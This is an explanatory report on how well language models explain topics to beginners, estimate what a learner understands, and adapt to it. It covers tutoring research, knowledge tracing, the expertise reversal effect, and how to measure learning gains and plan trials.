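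The researchers think that models are so strongly geared towards correct answers that this overrides the instruction. But they deliberately told the models little about what weak students are like and gave no examples of real students' errors. To play the user with the positive test result, a model has to treat the test's 99% as the chance of being ill in every new case. "Limited grasp" doesn't specify that mistake, and getting random questions wrong wouldn't reproduce it, so a more detailed instruction might work better.

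Having the models play different students improved their estimates of difficulty when the estimates from all the roles were averaged. Averaging raised the typical correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47, although any single role could make the estimates better or worse. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to errors cancelling out in the average rather than to the models understanding weak students.

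A model could still sound like a beginner while getting the answers right. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) tested this with recordings of ten American university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems in tutoring software. The recordings contain 630 remarks, each followed by an attempt at a step that the software marked right or wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to produce the next one, thinking aloud as a novice. In a second version, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

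GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed far more neatly from what came before. One student said only "Two atoms", while GPT-4.1 continued with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went through the whole problem, from the formula for glucose to the amount of hydrogen. When a student said "Let's get the second hint", GPT-4.1 again explained the full solution, although the student was plainly stuck. The extra information made GPT-4.1's remarks even longer and more orderly.

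Borchers and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 how likely a student was to get the next step right. The students got about 36% of steps right.

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average chance of success it gave | Steps it marked as successes when asked for yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| The student's last remark | 69% | 42% |
| The remark, the problem, earlier entries and feedback | 83% | 56% |

GPT-4.1 overestimated students' chances of success every time, though by much less when it had to answer yes or no. More information about the student raised its estimates. It also barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong. In pairs of one successful and one failed step, it gave the successful step a higher chance 53% of the time with little information and 57% with more. A tutor that puts a student's chances at 83% when they are 36% will move on too soon or withdraw help that the student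 still needs.

These results come from ten students in one subject. People also speak in fragments even when they understand something, so part of the difference between beginners and models may come from comparing speech with writing. No one checked how well a human tutor could predict success from a single remark, which is probably hard. The researchers got similar results from WizardLM-2, a small open model, but both models are old by late 2026.

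Borchers and colleagues suggest that models write like this because they learn from polished solutions by experts and don't have a human's limited working memory. They also mention that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. This preference training may also make models less like beginners, but the study can't show whether it does because it didn't compare a model before and after that training.

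This is the best supported of the three claims, at least for models that are only given an instruction. It may not hold for models trained on real students' answers. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuned models to simulate students of different abilities and got encouraging estimates of how hard questions were. It still concludes that such models can't yet replace trying out important exams on real people. How well models can simulate students matters to developers who use simulated students to train AI tutors.

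### What models know about teaching

An explainer with enough pedagogical content knowledge doesn't have to think like a beginner, and models do well on the closest thing to a large test of that knowledge. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) tested 97 models on 920 multiple-choice questions they collected from exams that help decide teachers' careers in Chile. Scores ranged from 28% to 89%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. The researchers estimate that teachers would get about 50%.

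The comparison with teachers is rough. It uses teachers' average marks for whole exams, since nobody has published their results on individual questions. The researchers also removed about a tenth of the questions, which most models got wrong and which turned out to have flaws such as ambiguous wording. The teachers' marks still include questions like these, so the teachers' real disadvantage is probably smaller than it appears.

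The exams also cover much more than how to explain a topic. One question is how a preschool teacher could tell that children can describe natural objects. The right answer is a child who rubs some seeds and says "Prickly", not one who collects leaves or draws stones. Another is about John Bowlby's theory of attachment between children and their carers. A model could answer both questions without knowing why people confuse a test's sensitivity with their chance of being ill.

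Current models are also good at marking students' work, which is closer to what a tutor does. On Vals AI's *SAGE* (2026), a test of grading handwritten maths, Claude Opus 5.5 led in November 2026 with 91.3%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 90.5%. But a model can correctly mark an answer as wrong without identifying what led the student to it.

*Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) points out that the Chilean questions only show whether models can pass teacher-training exams. Lelièvre and colleagues agree that recognising a good strategy in a list is different from using one in a conversation. An exam question about the medical example would state that a student had confused two percentages and offer four ways to respond. A real user would say they are 99% likely to be ill, and the model would have to notice the mistake, work out its cause and come up with a response.

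A high score on the exam will mean even less if developers train models specifically to pass it. *Application-Driven Pedagogical Knowledge Optimization of Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes open models trained to know more about teaching and evaluates them only on the Chilean questions.

Other tests look at how models behave in conversation, but they replace either the student or the person judging the teaching.

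- In *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), an LLM judge evaluated tutoring dialogues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 87.1% of its comparisons and GPT-4o 60.7%. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model that may have its own taste in explanations.
- Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) had teaching experts play students and compare models. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on every criterion, including adapting to the learner. But an expert playing a beginner may run into the same trouble as a model playing one.
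- According to Edtech Insiders' *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, a test called EduClaw-Bench followed AI tutors through 30 days with simulated learners. Almost none of them, including those built on GPT-5.5, kept up good tutoring throughout.

### Explaining to a beginner

Models may even be able to make up for part of the experts' blind spot, because they can look for patterns in records of experts' work even when the experts can't describe what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 maths tutoring conversations with primary school pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. They asked GPT-4o to write down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that an earlier team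 had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

They then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, showed most of them one of the guides, and asked each person to reply to five pupils' mistakes. The analysis included 456 people. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were, and the researchers compared these scores with those for experts' replies to the same mistakes.

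| Guide the novices saw | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, based on the conversations | −0.09 (slightly above the experts) |

A model that had seen what experts do wrote a better guide than the one based on the experts' own descriptions. However, the clear improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's guide told novices to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies started with something like "Good try", which may well keep a child going but doesn't correct a misconception.

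An experiment in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself gives better evidence that it learned something about teaching maths. Its replies got higher marks for usefulness with the guide based on conversations than with general tutoring tips from two universities' websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote better replies with guides they had drawn from the conversations than with the guide from interviews. The much weaker Claude 3 Haiku did not, so models seem to gain this ability as they improve.

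No pupil read any of these replies, and language models did nearly all the scoring. When eight experienced tutors rated a sample, they agreed with GPT-4o fairly well on which replies were caring (correlation 0.79) but less well on which were useful (0.54).

One of the conversations illustrates a problem that the scores don't always reflect. A pupil has to work out 6 × 9 + 2 and answers 99. Without a guide, GPT-4o explained the steps and gave the answer, 56. With a guide, it asked what 6 times 9 is and what the pupil gets after adding 2. This leaves more of the work to the pupil, but in neither case did GPT-4o try to find out how the pupil got 99. Since 99 is 9 × 11, the pupil may have added 9 and 2 first and then multiplied by 9 instead of 6. If so, the question about 6 times 9 would lead to the right answer this time without clearing up the pupil's confusion about the order of operations.

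The students who learned how zips work from ChatGPT's explanations are evidence that models can explain things to beginners, and none of the findings above suggests otherwise. The models' long explanations of circuit faults failed, but overall the human experts' short ones did no better.

If a model is bad at predicting and imitating beginners, this hurts its explanations more when it has only a single reply than in a conversation, where it can ask readers what they find hard instead of guessing.

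## Finding out what a user understands and fitting the explanation to it

To adapt an explanation, an assistant has to estimate what the user understands and then fit the explanation to it. Asking users what they find hard doesn't remove either step, because the assistant still has to interpret their answers and change its explanation to match. Either step can fail while the other succeeds. An assistant might notice that a user has confused two percentages and still send its standard paragraph on Bayes' theorem, or it might carefully rewrite its reply to fix a confusion the user doesn't have.

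### Telling experts what a client knows

Some of the clearest evidence that it matters to find out what a user understands comes from experiments with computer helpdesks. In *Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson’s Knowledge*, Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2004) paired 60 advanced computer science students, as experts, with 60 psychology and humanities students, as clients. The pairs exchanged typed messages from different rooms. Each client sent six prepared questions, such as why Internet Explorer printed only one frame of a web page, and could write back as often as they liked.

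One group of experts saw a small form beside the conversation. It showed ratings of the client's knowledge of computers, the internet and two technical terms related to the question, based on a test the client had taken. A second group saw the same form with a random earlier client's results, and a third saw no form. Clients answered the six questions before and after the conversation, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3.

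| What the expert saw | Client's score before | Client's score after | Average gain | Questions the client sent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True information about the client | 0.46 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 2.15 |
| No information | 0.68 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 4.35 |
| Information about someone else | 0.58 | 1.37 | 0.80 | 4.70 |

Clients whose experts saw the random form learned the least, which suggests that the true information helped by doing more than reminding experts that they were writing for a layperson. Clients whose experts had true information started with slightly lower scores, which left them more room to improve, but they also finished with the highest scores.

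Experts wrote somewhat more for clients who seemed to know less, but the correlation was only −0.32, so they must have adapted in other ways too. In another experiment by the group, experts thought aloud while they wrote. Those who knew the client's level varied both the kind and the amount of information they gave.

An assistant may get some of this benefit without testing its users. In an earlier helpdesk experiment, clients rated their own knowledge. When experts saw the ratings, clients learned more and wrote back about half as often.

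The same researchers also tested whether overestimating or underestimating clients is worse. In 45 pairs, they gave the expert a rating of the client's knowledge that was accurate, too high or too low. The experts believed the false ratings and adapted their explanations to them, and clients learned less in both cases. Overestimated clients asked more questions because they didn't understand, while underestimated clients mostly asked for information that the explanation had left out. So a very simple explanation isn't necessarily the safe choice when the explainer is unsure how much the client knows.

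### How well tutors judge it themselves

The helpdesk experts got their information from a form, but tutors usually have to work out from the conversation what a learner understands. *Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) tested how well tutors do this. In the study, 21 biology teachers and 25 biology students each taught a German seventh-grader about blood circulation. Halfway through and at the end, the pupil drew the path blood takes through the body, and the tutor separately drew the path as they thought the pupil understood it. The researchers scored both drawings from 0 to 11, where 10 or 11 meant a correct understanding.

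Halfway through, the tutors' drawings scored 8.09 on average and the pupils' scored 6.52. By the end, the averages were 10.07 and 7.93. The typical tutor now believed that the pupil understood circulation correctly, while the average pupil still misunderstood it. The tutors' confidence in their judgement had also risen from 2.33 to 2.93 on a four-point scale.

The teachers had taught for 13 years on average, but their drawings were no more accurate than the students'. However, the more confident teachers tended to be more accurate, while the students' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Another analysis of 21 teachers and 25 students found that the teachers were better at judging how many concepts a pupil knew. Experience may therefore help tutors more with judging how much a pupil knows than with working out the pupil's whole picture of a topic.

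Herppich and colleagues cite a similar finding by Chi, Siler and Jeong (2004), whose tutors overestimated how much students understood and underestimated how much they misunderstood. The tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had grasped, but were very poor at working out what the student believed instead. In the medical example, such a tutor might notice that the user hasn't mentioned how rare the disease is, but miss that the user thinks 99% is their chance of being ill. Asking "Do you understand?" is unlikely to reveal this either, because students' answers to such questions can be very misleading.

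Students still learn more from one-to-one tutoring than from ordinary teaching, so an AI tutor that judged learners as badly as these tutors did could also help them. The helpdesk results suggest that better judgement would make it more helpful.

### Estimating mastery from answers

Tutoring software has long estimated what learners know from their answers to exercises, a method called knowledge tracing. The best-known version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, dates from a 1994 paper by Corbett and Anderson. It estimates the probability that the learner has mastered each skill and updates that estimate after every answer.

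The update allows for two kinds of misleading answer. A learner who has mastered the skill may slip and answer wrongly, and one who hasn't may guess correctly. If P is the probability of mastery before the answer, then after a correct answer it becomes

P(mastered | correct) = P × (1 − slip) / ( P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess )

and after a wrong answer it becomes

P(mastered | wrong) = P × slip / ( P × slip + (1 − P) × (1 − guess) )

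Suppose the probability of mastery is 0.40, the chance of a slip is 0.10 and the chance of a lucky guess is 0.20. A correct answer raises the probability of mastery to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08.

This is the same calculation as in the medical example, with mastery in place of the disease and a correct answer in place of a positive test. The starting probability of 0.40 is the base rate, and the chance of a lucky guess is the false positive rate.

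The software then allows for the possibility that the learner picked up the skill while working on the exercise:

new P = P after the answer + (1 − P after the answer) × chance of learning

With a 0.10 chance of learning, an estimate of 0.75 rises to 0.775, and an estimate of 0.08 rises to about 0.17. The next answer updates the new value. A second correct answer would raise 0.775 to about 0.94, before the chance of learning is applied again.

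A question provides more information when its answer is hard to guess. If the user types a number instead of choosing from a list, the chance of a lucky guess might be only 0.01. A single correct answer would then raise the probability of mastery from 0.40 to 0.98. This is one reason to have the user work out a new case, such as the one where 1 person in 100 is ill.

But the method only records whether an answer is right or wrong. The estimates for users who answer 99%, 95% and 0.1% to the original question would all drop to 0.08, although each user probably made a different mistake. The estimate shows that they need help, but not what kind. Developers can track narrower skills, such as telling the two percentages apart or counting false positives, but they have to identify these skills and write questions that test each one. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly broad list of skills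 can produce estimates that are consistent with each other but useless for teaching.

### Reading a conversation

Ordinary conversation contains few answers that software can mark right or wrong. Suppose the user reads the count of 1,000 people and replies, "So the test is usually wrong?" The user may have understood that most positive results are false, or may believe that the test gives most people the wrong result, when it is right for about 95% of them. Someone who replies "OK, thanks" may have understood everything or may have lost interest.

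Knowledge tracing needs several answers that test the same skill, but users rarely give these in a conversation, and an assistant may have to choose its explanation after a single message. Users can also repeat an explanation's wording without understanding it.

Recent systems use language models to assess learners from what they write. Adak and colleagues describe one that identifies the skills involved in each exchange between a tutor and a student and estimates whether the student used them correctly. Others estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of the questions, or look for signs of confusion and frustration. These richer descriptions could be more useful for choosing an explanation, but they are harder to infer reliably than mastery of a single skill. GPT-4.1's estimates for the chemistry students, for example, were far too optimistic.

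### Whether models use what they know about a learner

A good estimate of what a learner understands doesn't help if the reply stays the same. *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) tested whether replies change when information about the learner is removed. The study used 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations in tutoring software while a parent helped. Three language models suggested what the parent could say next. The full instructions included the child's correct steps, wrong steps and hints, the skills involved, and the software's suggested next step. Five other versions each left out one of these five items. Across all six versions, the models produced 1,350 replies.

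If a model adapts to a child's mistakes, its reply should change when those mistakes are left out of its instructions. The researchers measured changes in meaning by turning each reply into a list of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Removing the incorrect steps from Llama3-70B's instructions changed its replies significantly, but none of the other 14 combinations of model and missing information made a significant difference, including all those where the skills were missing. With 15 tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

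However, the test could easily have missed real changes. It compared the difference between two replies about the same moment with the difference between randomly paired replies, most about different moments. A reply could change noticeably and still be closer to its original than to a reply about another equation. The results are therefore weaker evidence that the models ignored the children than they appear.

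Borchers and Shou also used a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to judge whether the replies followed good tutoring practice. The smallest model, Llama3-8B, got the highest ratings, although its suggestions were often generic. When one child wanted to start solving 2x + 1 = 5x + 10 by dividing by 2 or 5, the model suggested asking about the child's plan so far. That is a sensible question, but it would suit almost any child and any equation, so high ratings for teaching style don't show that a model has adapted to the learner.

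All three models date from 2024. In *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, Steiner and Hochweber (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a narrower problem. They gave each model a list of maths tasks about linear functions, told it exactly which ones a learner had mastered, and asked it to name every task the learner was ready to try next.

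| What else the model received | Exactly the right set of tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task descriptions | 61.3% |
| An instruction to work out first which tasks depend on others | 62.8% |
| A list of which tasks depend on others | 96.3% |
| A list of every possible combination of mastered tasks | 98.2% |

A learner has to find a line's slope and intercept on a graph before writing its equation. A model that misses this dependency may recommend writing the equation too early. The models could use information about the learner well only when they were also told which skills depend on which. Asking them to work out these dependencies themselves made almost no difference overall, and their accuracy on slope tasks fell from 36.4% to 25.8%.

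Some dependencies may reflect the order in which a particular curriculum teaches the material, so a model that disagrees with the list isn't necessarily teaching badly. The study also tested only how well the models chose the next task, not how well they explained it. Once the dependencies and the learner's state are known, an ordinary program can choose the next task, so an assistant could leave that choice to the program and concentrate on the explanation.

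Models may also stop adapting as a conversation goes on. Adak and colleagues mention a study in which tutors meant to write at a given proficiency level drifted from it during long conversations.

### How much support to give

Estimating the learner state is worthwhile only if different people need different explanations. The best evidence that they do comes from research on prior knowledge. Support that helps beginners can hold back more knowledgeable learners, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains it in terms of working memory, the small amount of information that people can keep in mind at once. Support keeps beginners from overloading their working memory, but people who already know the material don't need it and may have to spend effort on details that don't help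 them.

Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People with little prior knowledge learned about 0.51 standard deviations more with high support than with low support, while people with a lot of prior knowledge learned about 0.43 standard deviations more with low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few studies covered primary schools.

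These opposite effects can nearly cancel out in an average. If half of an assistant's users were beginners and half were knowledgeable, giving everyone more support would improve learning by only about 0.04 standard deviations on average. A developer who looked only at that figure might conclude that the amount of support doesn't matter, although it would matter a lot to both groups.

The effect also applies to explanations. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), 93 students learned about statistical data analysis, some with explanations and some without. An introductory text with extra examples and illustrations made some of the students relative "experts". The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it.

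In the medical example, a beginner may need to see all 1,000 people counted. A user who has taken a statistics class may need only a reminder that the disease is rare, and could find the full count tedious. This fits the results of the South Korean trial.

No exact line separates beginners from experts, or a lot of support from a little. Someone can be an expert in one part of a topic and a beginner in another, like a nurse who knows what a false positive is but has never calculated how many to expect.

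### Writing for a school level

Users often ask for an explanation at a certain level, like one a child could follow. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could provide this. They collected 13,392 questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and had GPT-4 answer them for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education.

People acting as educators then read explanations for 400 of the questions and decided which level each one suited. They chose the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Most of the explanations seemed suited to high school. The researchers also searched the web for explanations at each level for 40 questions, and these matched the intended level 79% of the time.

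The researchers also measured readability using the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier texts. GPT-4's explanations averaged 53.8 for elementary school, 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school. The averages are in the right order, but individual scores typically varied by about 14 points around them, so the levels overlapped heavily. Most explanations were in the range for high school and college. Explanations for graduate students were longer and used rarer words, but many were not much harder to read than the others.

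In a second experiment, adults judged whether the explanations told them something new that connected with what they already knew. GPT-4's graduate-level explanations did this for people with graduate degrees in physics on only 19% of the questions. Many explanations were probably too simple for them. Even someone who learned only basic physics at school learns little from reading that the sky is blue because sunlight hits "little bits of air" and scatters.

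GPT-4 is an old model, and the three newer ones that the researchers checked for readability were small. The researchers also chose web explanations to suit each level, which gave those explanations an advantage. Current models may do better, but a school level still only roughly describes what someone knows. A physics graduate may know nothing about medical tests, and two people with the same education can have different misconceptions about them.

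### Conversations that seem adaptive

An assistant can adjust its explanation during a conversation, but an assistant that seems more attentive doesn't necessarily teach more. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) studied 277 people who spent up to 15 minutes learning about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, an open model. The researchers told one version of the model only to explain the topic, and the other to build the explanation together with the user by checking what the user understood and adjusting its help.

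| | Told only to explain | Told to check and adjust |
|---|---|---|
| How cooperative users found it (1–5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| How well users felt they understood, before and after (1–5) | 2.4 → 3.7 | 2.5 → 3.8 |
| Questions about the topic answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions about using the knowledge answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

The version that checked users' understanding and adjusted its explanations asked more questions and gave shorter replies, and users wrote more messages to it. They noticed the difference and rated it as more cooperative, but they did not understand the topic significantly better. If preference training rewarded assistants for seeming cooperative, it would favour this version without improving what people learned.

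One possible reason is that the model checked users' understanding more than it adjusted its explanations. In 14 conversations, users indicated that they hadn't understood something. According to a readability formula, the model's later explanations became about 14–15% less complex for sleep and black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. Fourteen conversations are too few to show how the model usually responds, but its adjustments in them were clearly inconsistent.

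Users who explained more of the topic themselves did slightly better on the test. Explaining may have helped them, or people who understood more may have had more to explain. Users of the cooperative version had more very high and very low scores than the others, so that version may have helped some people and hindered others. The experiment used an older model with brief instructions, so it is weak evidence about an assistant trained to adapt.

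### Simpler wording and repair

School levels and readability scores describe how an explanation is written, but simpler wording can leave a particular false belief uncorrected. Here are three possible replies to the user who believes they have a 99% chance of being ill.

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Use simpler words | "This illness is very rare, so you are probably fine. Your chance of having it is about 2 in 100." |
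| State a correct fact | "Your chance of being ill also depends on how common the illness is." |
| Repair the misconception | "The 99% is the share of ill people who test positive. You used it as the share of people with a positive test who are ill." |

The simple version is the most reassuring and the easiest to read, but the user may conclude that the assistant forgot about the test's 99% accuracy. The correct fact doesn't show them what was wrong with their reasoning. Only the last reply identifies the mistake, but it is the hardest to read. It still needs the count of 1,000 people to show why the two shares are so different.

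*Diagnosis and repair?*, by Jucks, Brummernhenrich and colleagues, cites research showing that experts who advise laypeople online generally don't notice how a layperson's understanding differs from the facts. When they do notice, they may give the correct information without explaining what is wrong with the layperson's idea.

*A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that people learned more from examples containing mistakes when they read an explanation of the mistake, or had to explain it themselves, than when nobody explained it. But these were other people's mistakes. People may find it harder to accept that their own reasoning was wrong, or may pay more attention because it was theirs.

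The helpdesk experiments and *ELI-WHY* looked mainly at how much people knew rather than at their specific false beliefs. The evidence is therefore better for adapting explanations to a person's level than for having an assistant diagnose and correct an individual misconception. But Sadler's study of science teachers suggests that knowing the common mistakes helps.

### When the estimate is wrong

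The random forms in the helpdesk experiment show why a wrong estimate can be worse than none. An assistant can easily make a wrong estimate if it guesses what users know from their job, spelling or vocabulary. A user who mentions being a doctor may still need an introduction to screening tests, because doctors confuse the two percentages too. A user who makes mistakes in English may need simpler sentences but still know a lot about statistics.

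An assistant that underestimates users may talk down to them. They then have to read things they already know, may miss the information they wanted, and may reasonably feel insulted. Correcting a misconception the user doesn't have can also confuse them. For example, someone who wrote "99%" only because it was the test's advertised accuracy may wonder why the assistant is correcting them.

Estimates can also go out of date. The user might read about false positives between conversations, or forget what they learned last month. An assistant that remembers its users could keep treating someone as a beginner, or as an expert, long after that is no longer true. The basic version of Bayesian knowledge tracing doesn't allow for forgetting, though later versions do.

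If the estimated probability that a user has mastered a skill is 0.75, one in four users with that estimate still lacks it and needs the explanation. Asking "What do you think the 99% tells you?" would help identify those users and reveal their mistake. If a user only wants to know how worried to be, the assistant could give the 2% first and then ask.

An assistant can also state its guess about what the user knows, which makes a wrong guess easier to correct. For example, it could say that it is assuming the user knows what a false positive is, and offer to explain. A user who doesn't know can then ask, and one who does has only one extra sentence to read. This works less well for misconceptions, because a user who confuses the two percentages doesn't know that there is anything to ask about.

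## How to measure whether someone has understood

Suppose a developer shows 200 users the reply that explains a positive result by counting 1,000 people, and 140 of them (70%) then correctly answer that the result means about a 2% chance of being ill. Some of those 140 may have already known the answer, copied it from the screen or memorised it without understanding it. A well-designed test can rule out these possibilities.

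### Designing the test

A pre-test keeps the developer from crediting the reply with knowledge that users already had. If 80 of the 200 users (40%) could solve a similar problem before reading the reply and 70% could afterward, the reply can't account for the whole 70%. But a pre-test may make users read more carefully than they normally would, so the reply could look slightly better than it is in everyday use.

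The rise from 40% to 70% could still come from practice on the pre-test. Comparing these users with people who had asked for the formula wouldn't show whether it did, because people who ask for formulas may be better at maths. Randomly assigning users to one reply or the other deals with both problems, because practice should then help both groups about equally and the groups differ in ability only by chance. The developer then has to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who barely read the reply. Otherwise one group might lose its least interested users and score higher as a result.

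Testing users afterwards, without the AI or its reply, keeps the developer from mistaking better performance with AI for learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reports that students do better at maths practice, programming and writing while they have access to AI, but that the effects are mixed once they work alone.

A near-transfer problem, such as the one where 1 person in 100 is ill and the answer is 17%, identifies users who have only memorised the 2%. A harder version would also change the subject, as the South Korean trial did with faulty tax returns.

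A difference in how well two replies teach may appear only later, as it did among beginners in the South Korean trial, so without a delayed test the developer might wrongly conclude that they teach equally well. But some people never return for that test. If the formula reply discouraged weaker users and they dropped out, the remaining users' scores would make it look better than it was, so researchers should report how many people left each group.

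The wording of the questions also matters. If every question gives its numbers as counts of people, users who saw the counting reply have an advantage. In the Harvard physics experiment, someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials wrote the test, which reduced this risk.

### Measuring the size of a gain

A group that starts at 80% can't improve by 30 percentage points, so raw gains make explanations look worse when people already know a lot. The normalised gain divides the improvement by the most that was possible:

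normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

= (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

A normalised gain of 0.5 means that a group gained half of what it could have gained, as when its score rises from 80% to 90%. The measure exaggerates small drops near the top of the scale, where a group that falls from 95% to 90% gets −1.

To compare two groups, researchers usually report a standardised effect size:

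d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary around the average. Suppose users who saw the counting reply average 62% on a longer test, users who saw the formula average 57%, and the standard deviation is 25 points. The effect size is 5 / 25 = 0.2, which means that the average user who saw the counting reply would score higher than about 58% of those who saw the formula. Effect sizes allow comparisons between tests with different scales, but they depend on who takes part. If everyone had a similar background and the standard deviation was only 10 points, the same five-point difference would give an effect size of 0.5.

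### Separating skill from difficulty

A score depends on how hard the questions were as well as on how much the person knows. Item response theory, which Balepur and colleagues used to compare plans, separates the two. In its two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = sigmoid( a × (θ − b) )

Here θ is the person's skill and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates people whose skill is just above b from people whose skill is just below it.

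Suppose the pre-test question has a difficulty of 0 and the post-test question has a difficulty of 1, both with a discrimination of 1.5. A user with a skill of 0.5 has a 68% chance of getting the pre-test question right. The reply then raises the user's skill to 1.5, so they also have a 68% chance of getting the harder post-test question right. Someone comparing the raw scores might conclude the user learned nothing, although without the reply their chance on the post-test question would have been only 32%.

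A question's discrimination, a, helps show whether it is worth asking. If a user's skill rises from 0 to 1, their chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0.5 rises from 27% to 73% when a is 2, but only from 46% to 54% when a is 0.3. A confusingly worded question could have low discrimination because even people who understand the idea often get it wrong.

Researchers need answers from many people to estimate these numbers, and the two tests have to share some questions or test-takers to be on the same scale. In a small trial, it is simpler to swap the pre-test and post-test for half the people in each group. Like basic knowledge tracing, the two-parameter model treats all wrong answers alike.

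### How many people a comparison needs

Even random groups differ a little by chance, so a trial needs enough people for a real difference to stand out. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the replies are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which is called its power.

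| Difference to detect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,270 |

Many experiments on explanations are much smaller. Ai and colleagues' experiment on faulty circuits had about 48 people in each of its three groups, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 standard deviations or more. It found no significant difference, but it could have missed an improvement large enough to matter to learners.

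Comparing two versions of the same model is harder than comparing a tutor with no tutor, because both versions probably teach something and the difference between them may be small. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 780 people in total, so if 30% miss the delayed test, the developer has to start with over 1,100. If pre-test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with post-test scores, accounting for them in the analysis roughly halves the number of people needed.

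A popular assistant has more than enough users for such a trial, but the trial takes much longer than collecting ratings. A rater can choose between two replies in a moment, while each person in a trial takes several tests over days or weeks, and by then the developer may have replaced both versions. In *EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, Apfel describes a review of teaching materials from ten vendors, only one of which had independent evidence that its AI features improved results. The organisation behind the review warns that unannounced AI updates make it hard for schools to be sure a product works.

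### The ladder of evidence

Adak and colleagues sort studies of AI tutors into five levels by the strongest claim about learners that each study supports. The examples here apply those levels to the medical case.

| Level of evidence | Example | Studies with this as their strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One response or part of the system works | The assistant correctly identifies that the user has swapped two percentages | 12 |
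| The teaching looks good | Teachers or an LLM judge give the counting reply a high rating | 49 |
| People do better on a task or behave differently | The user answers 2% with the reply on screen | 17 |
| People learn | The user does better on an unaided test than before | 9 |
| Learning carries over or lasts | The user can solve the tax problem, or still succeeds a month later | 1 |

The levels rank what studies claim, not how well they were done, so a careful study of teaching quality may be better than a sloppy study of learning. Few studies are at the top, but the others didn't necessarily fail, since some only set out to build a simulated student or a better way of detecting mistakes.

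Of the 88 studies, 87.5% evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 38.6% measured any result for the learner, including success on a task. Just nine did everything needed to study an adaptive tutor from start to finish: they estimated the learner's state, used that estimate to choose what to do next, followed an explicit teaching policy and measured a result.

Even a study with all four parts may not show that adapting helped, because the tutor might have taught just as well without any information about the learner. The helpdesk experiment controlled for this by giving some experts information about the wrong client. A trial of an AI tutor could similarly give some learners a tutor that adapts to someone else's answers.

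Good trials of AI in education are becoming more common. Fesler and colleagues found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools. A November update to that review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) by SCALE, an education research group at Stanford University, counted 52 such papers. Combining studies doesn't necessarily make the evidence more reliable, though. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recent meta-analyses that had reported favorable results for AI.

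### What tutoring benchmarks measure

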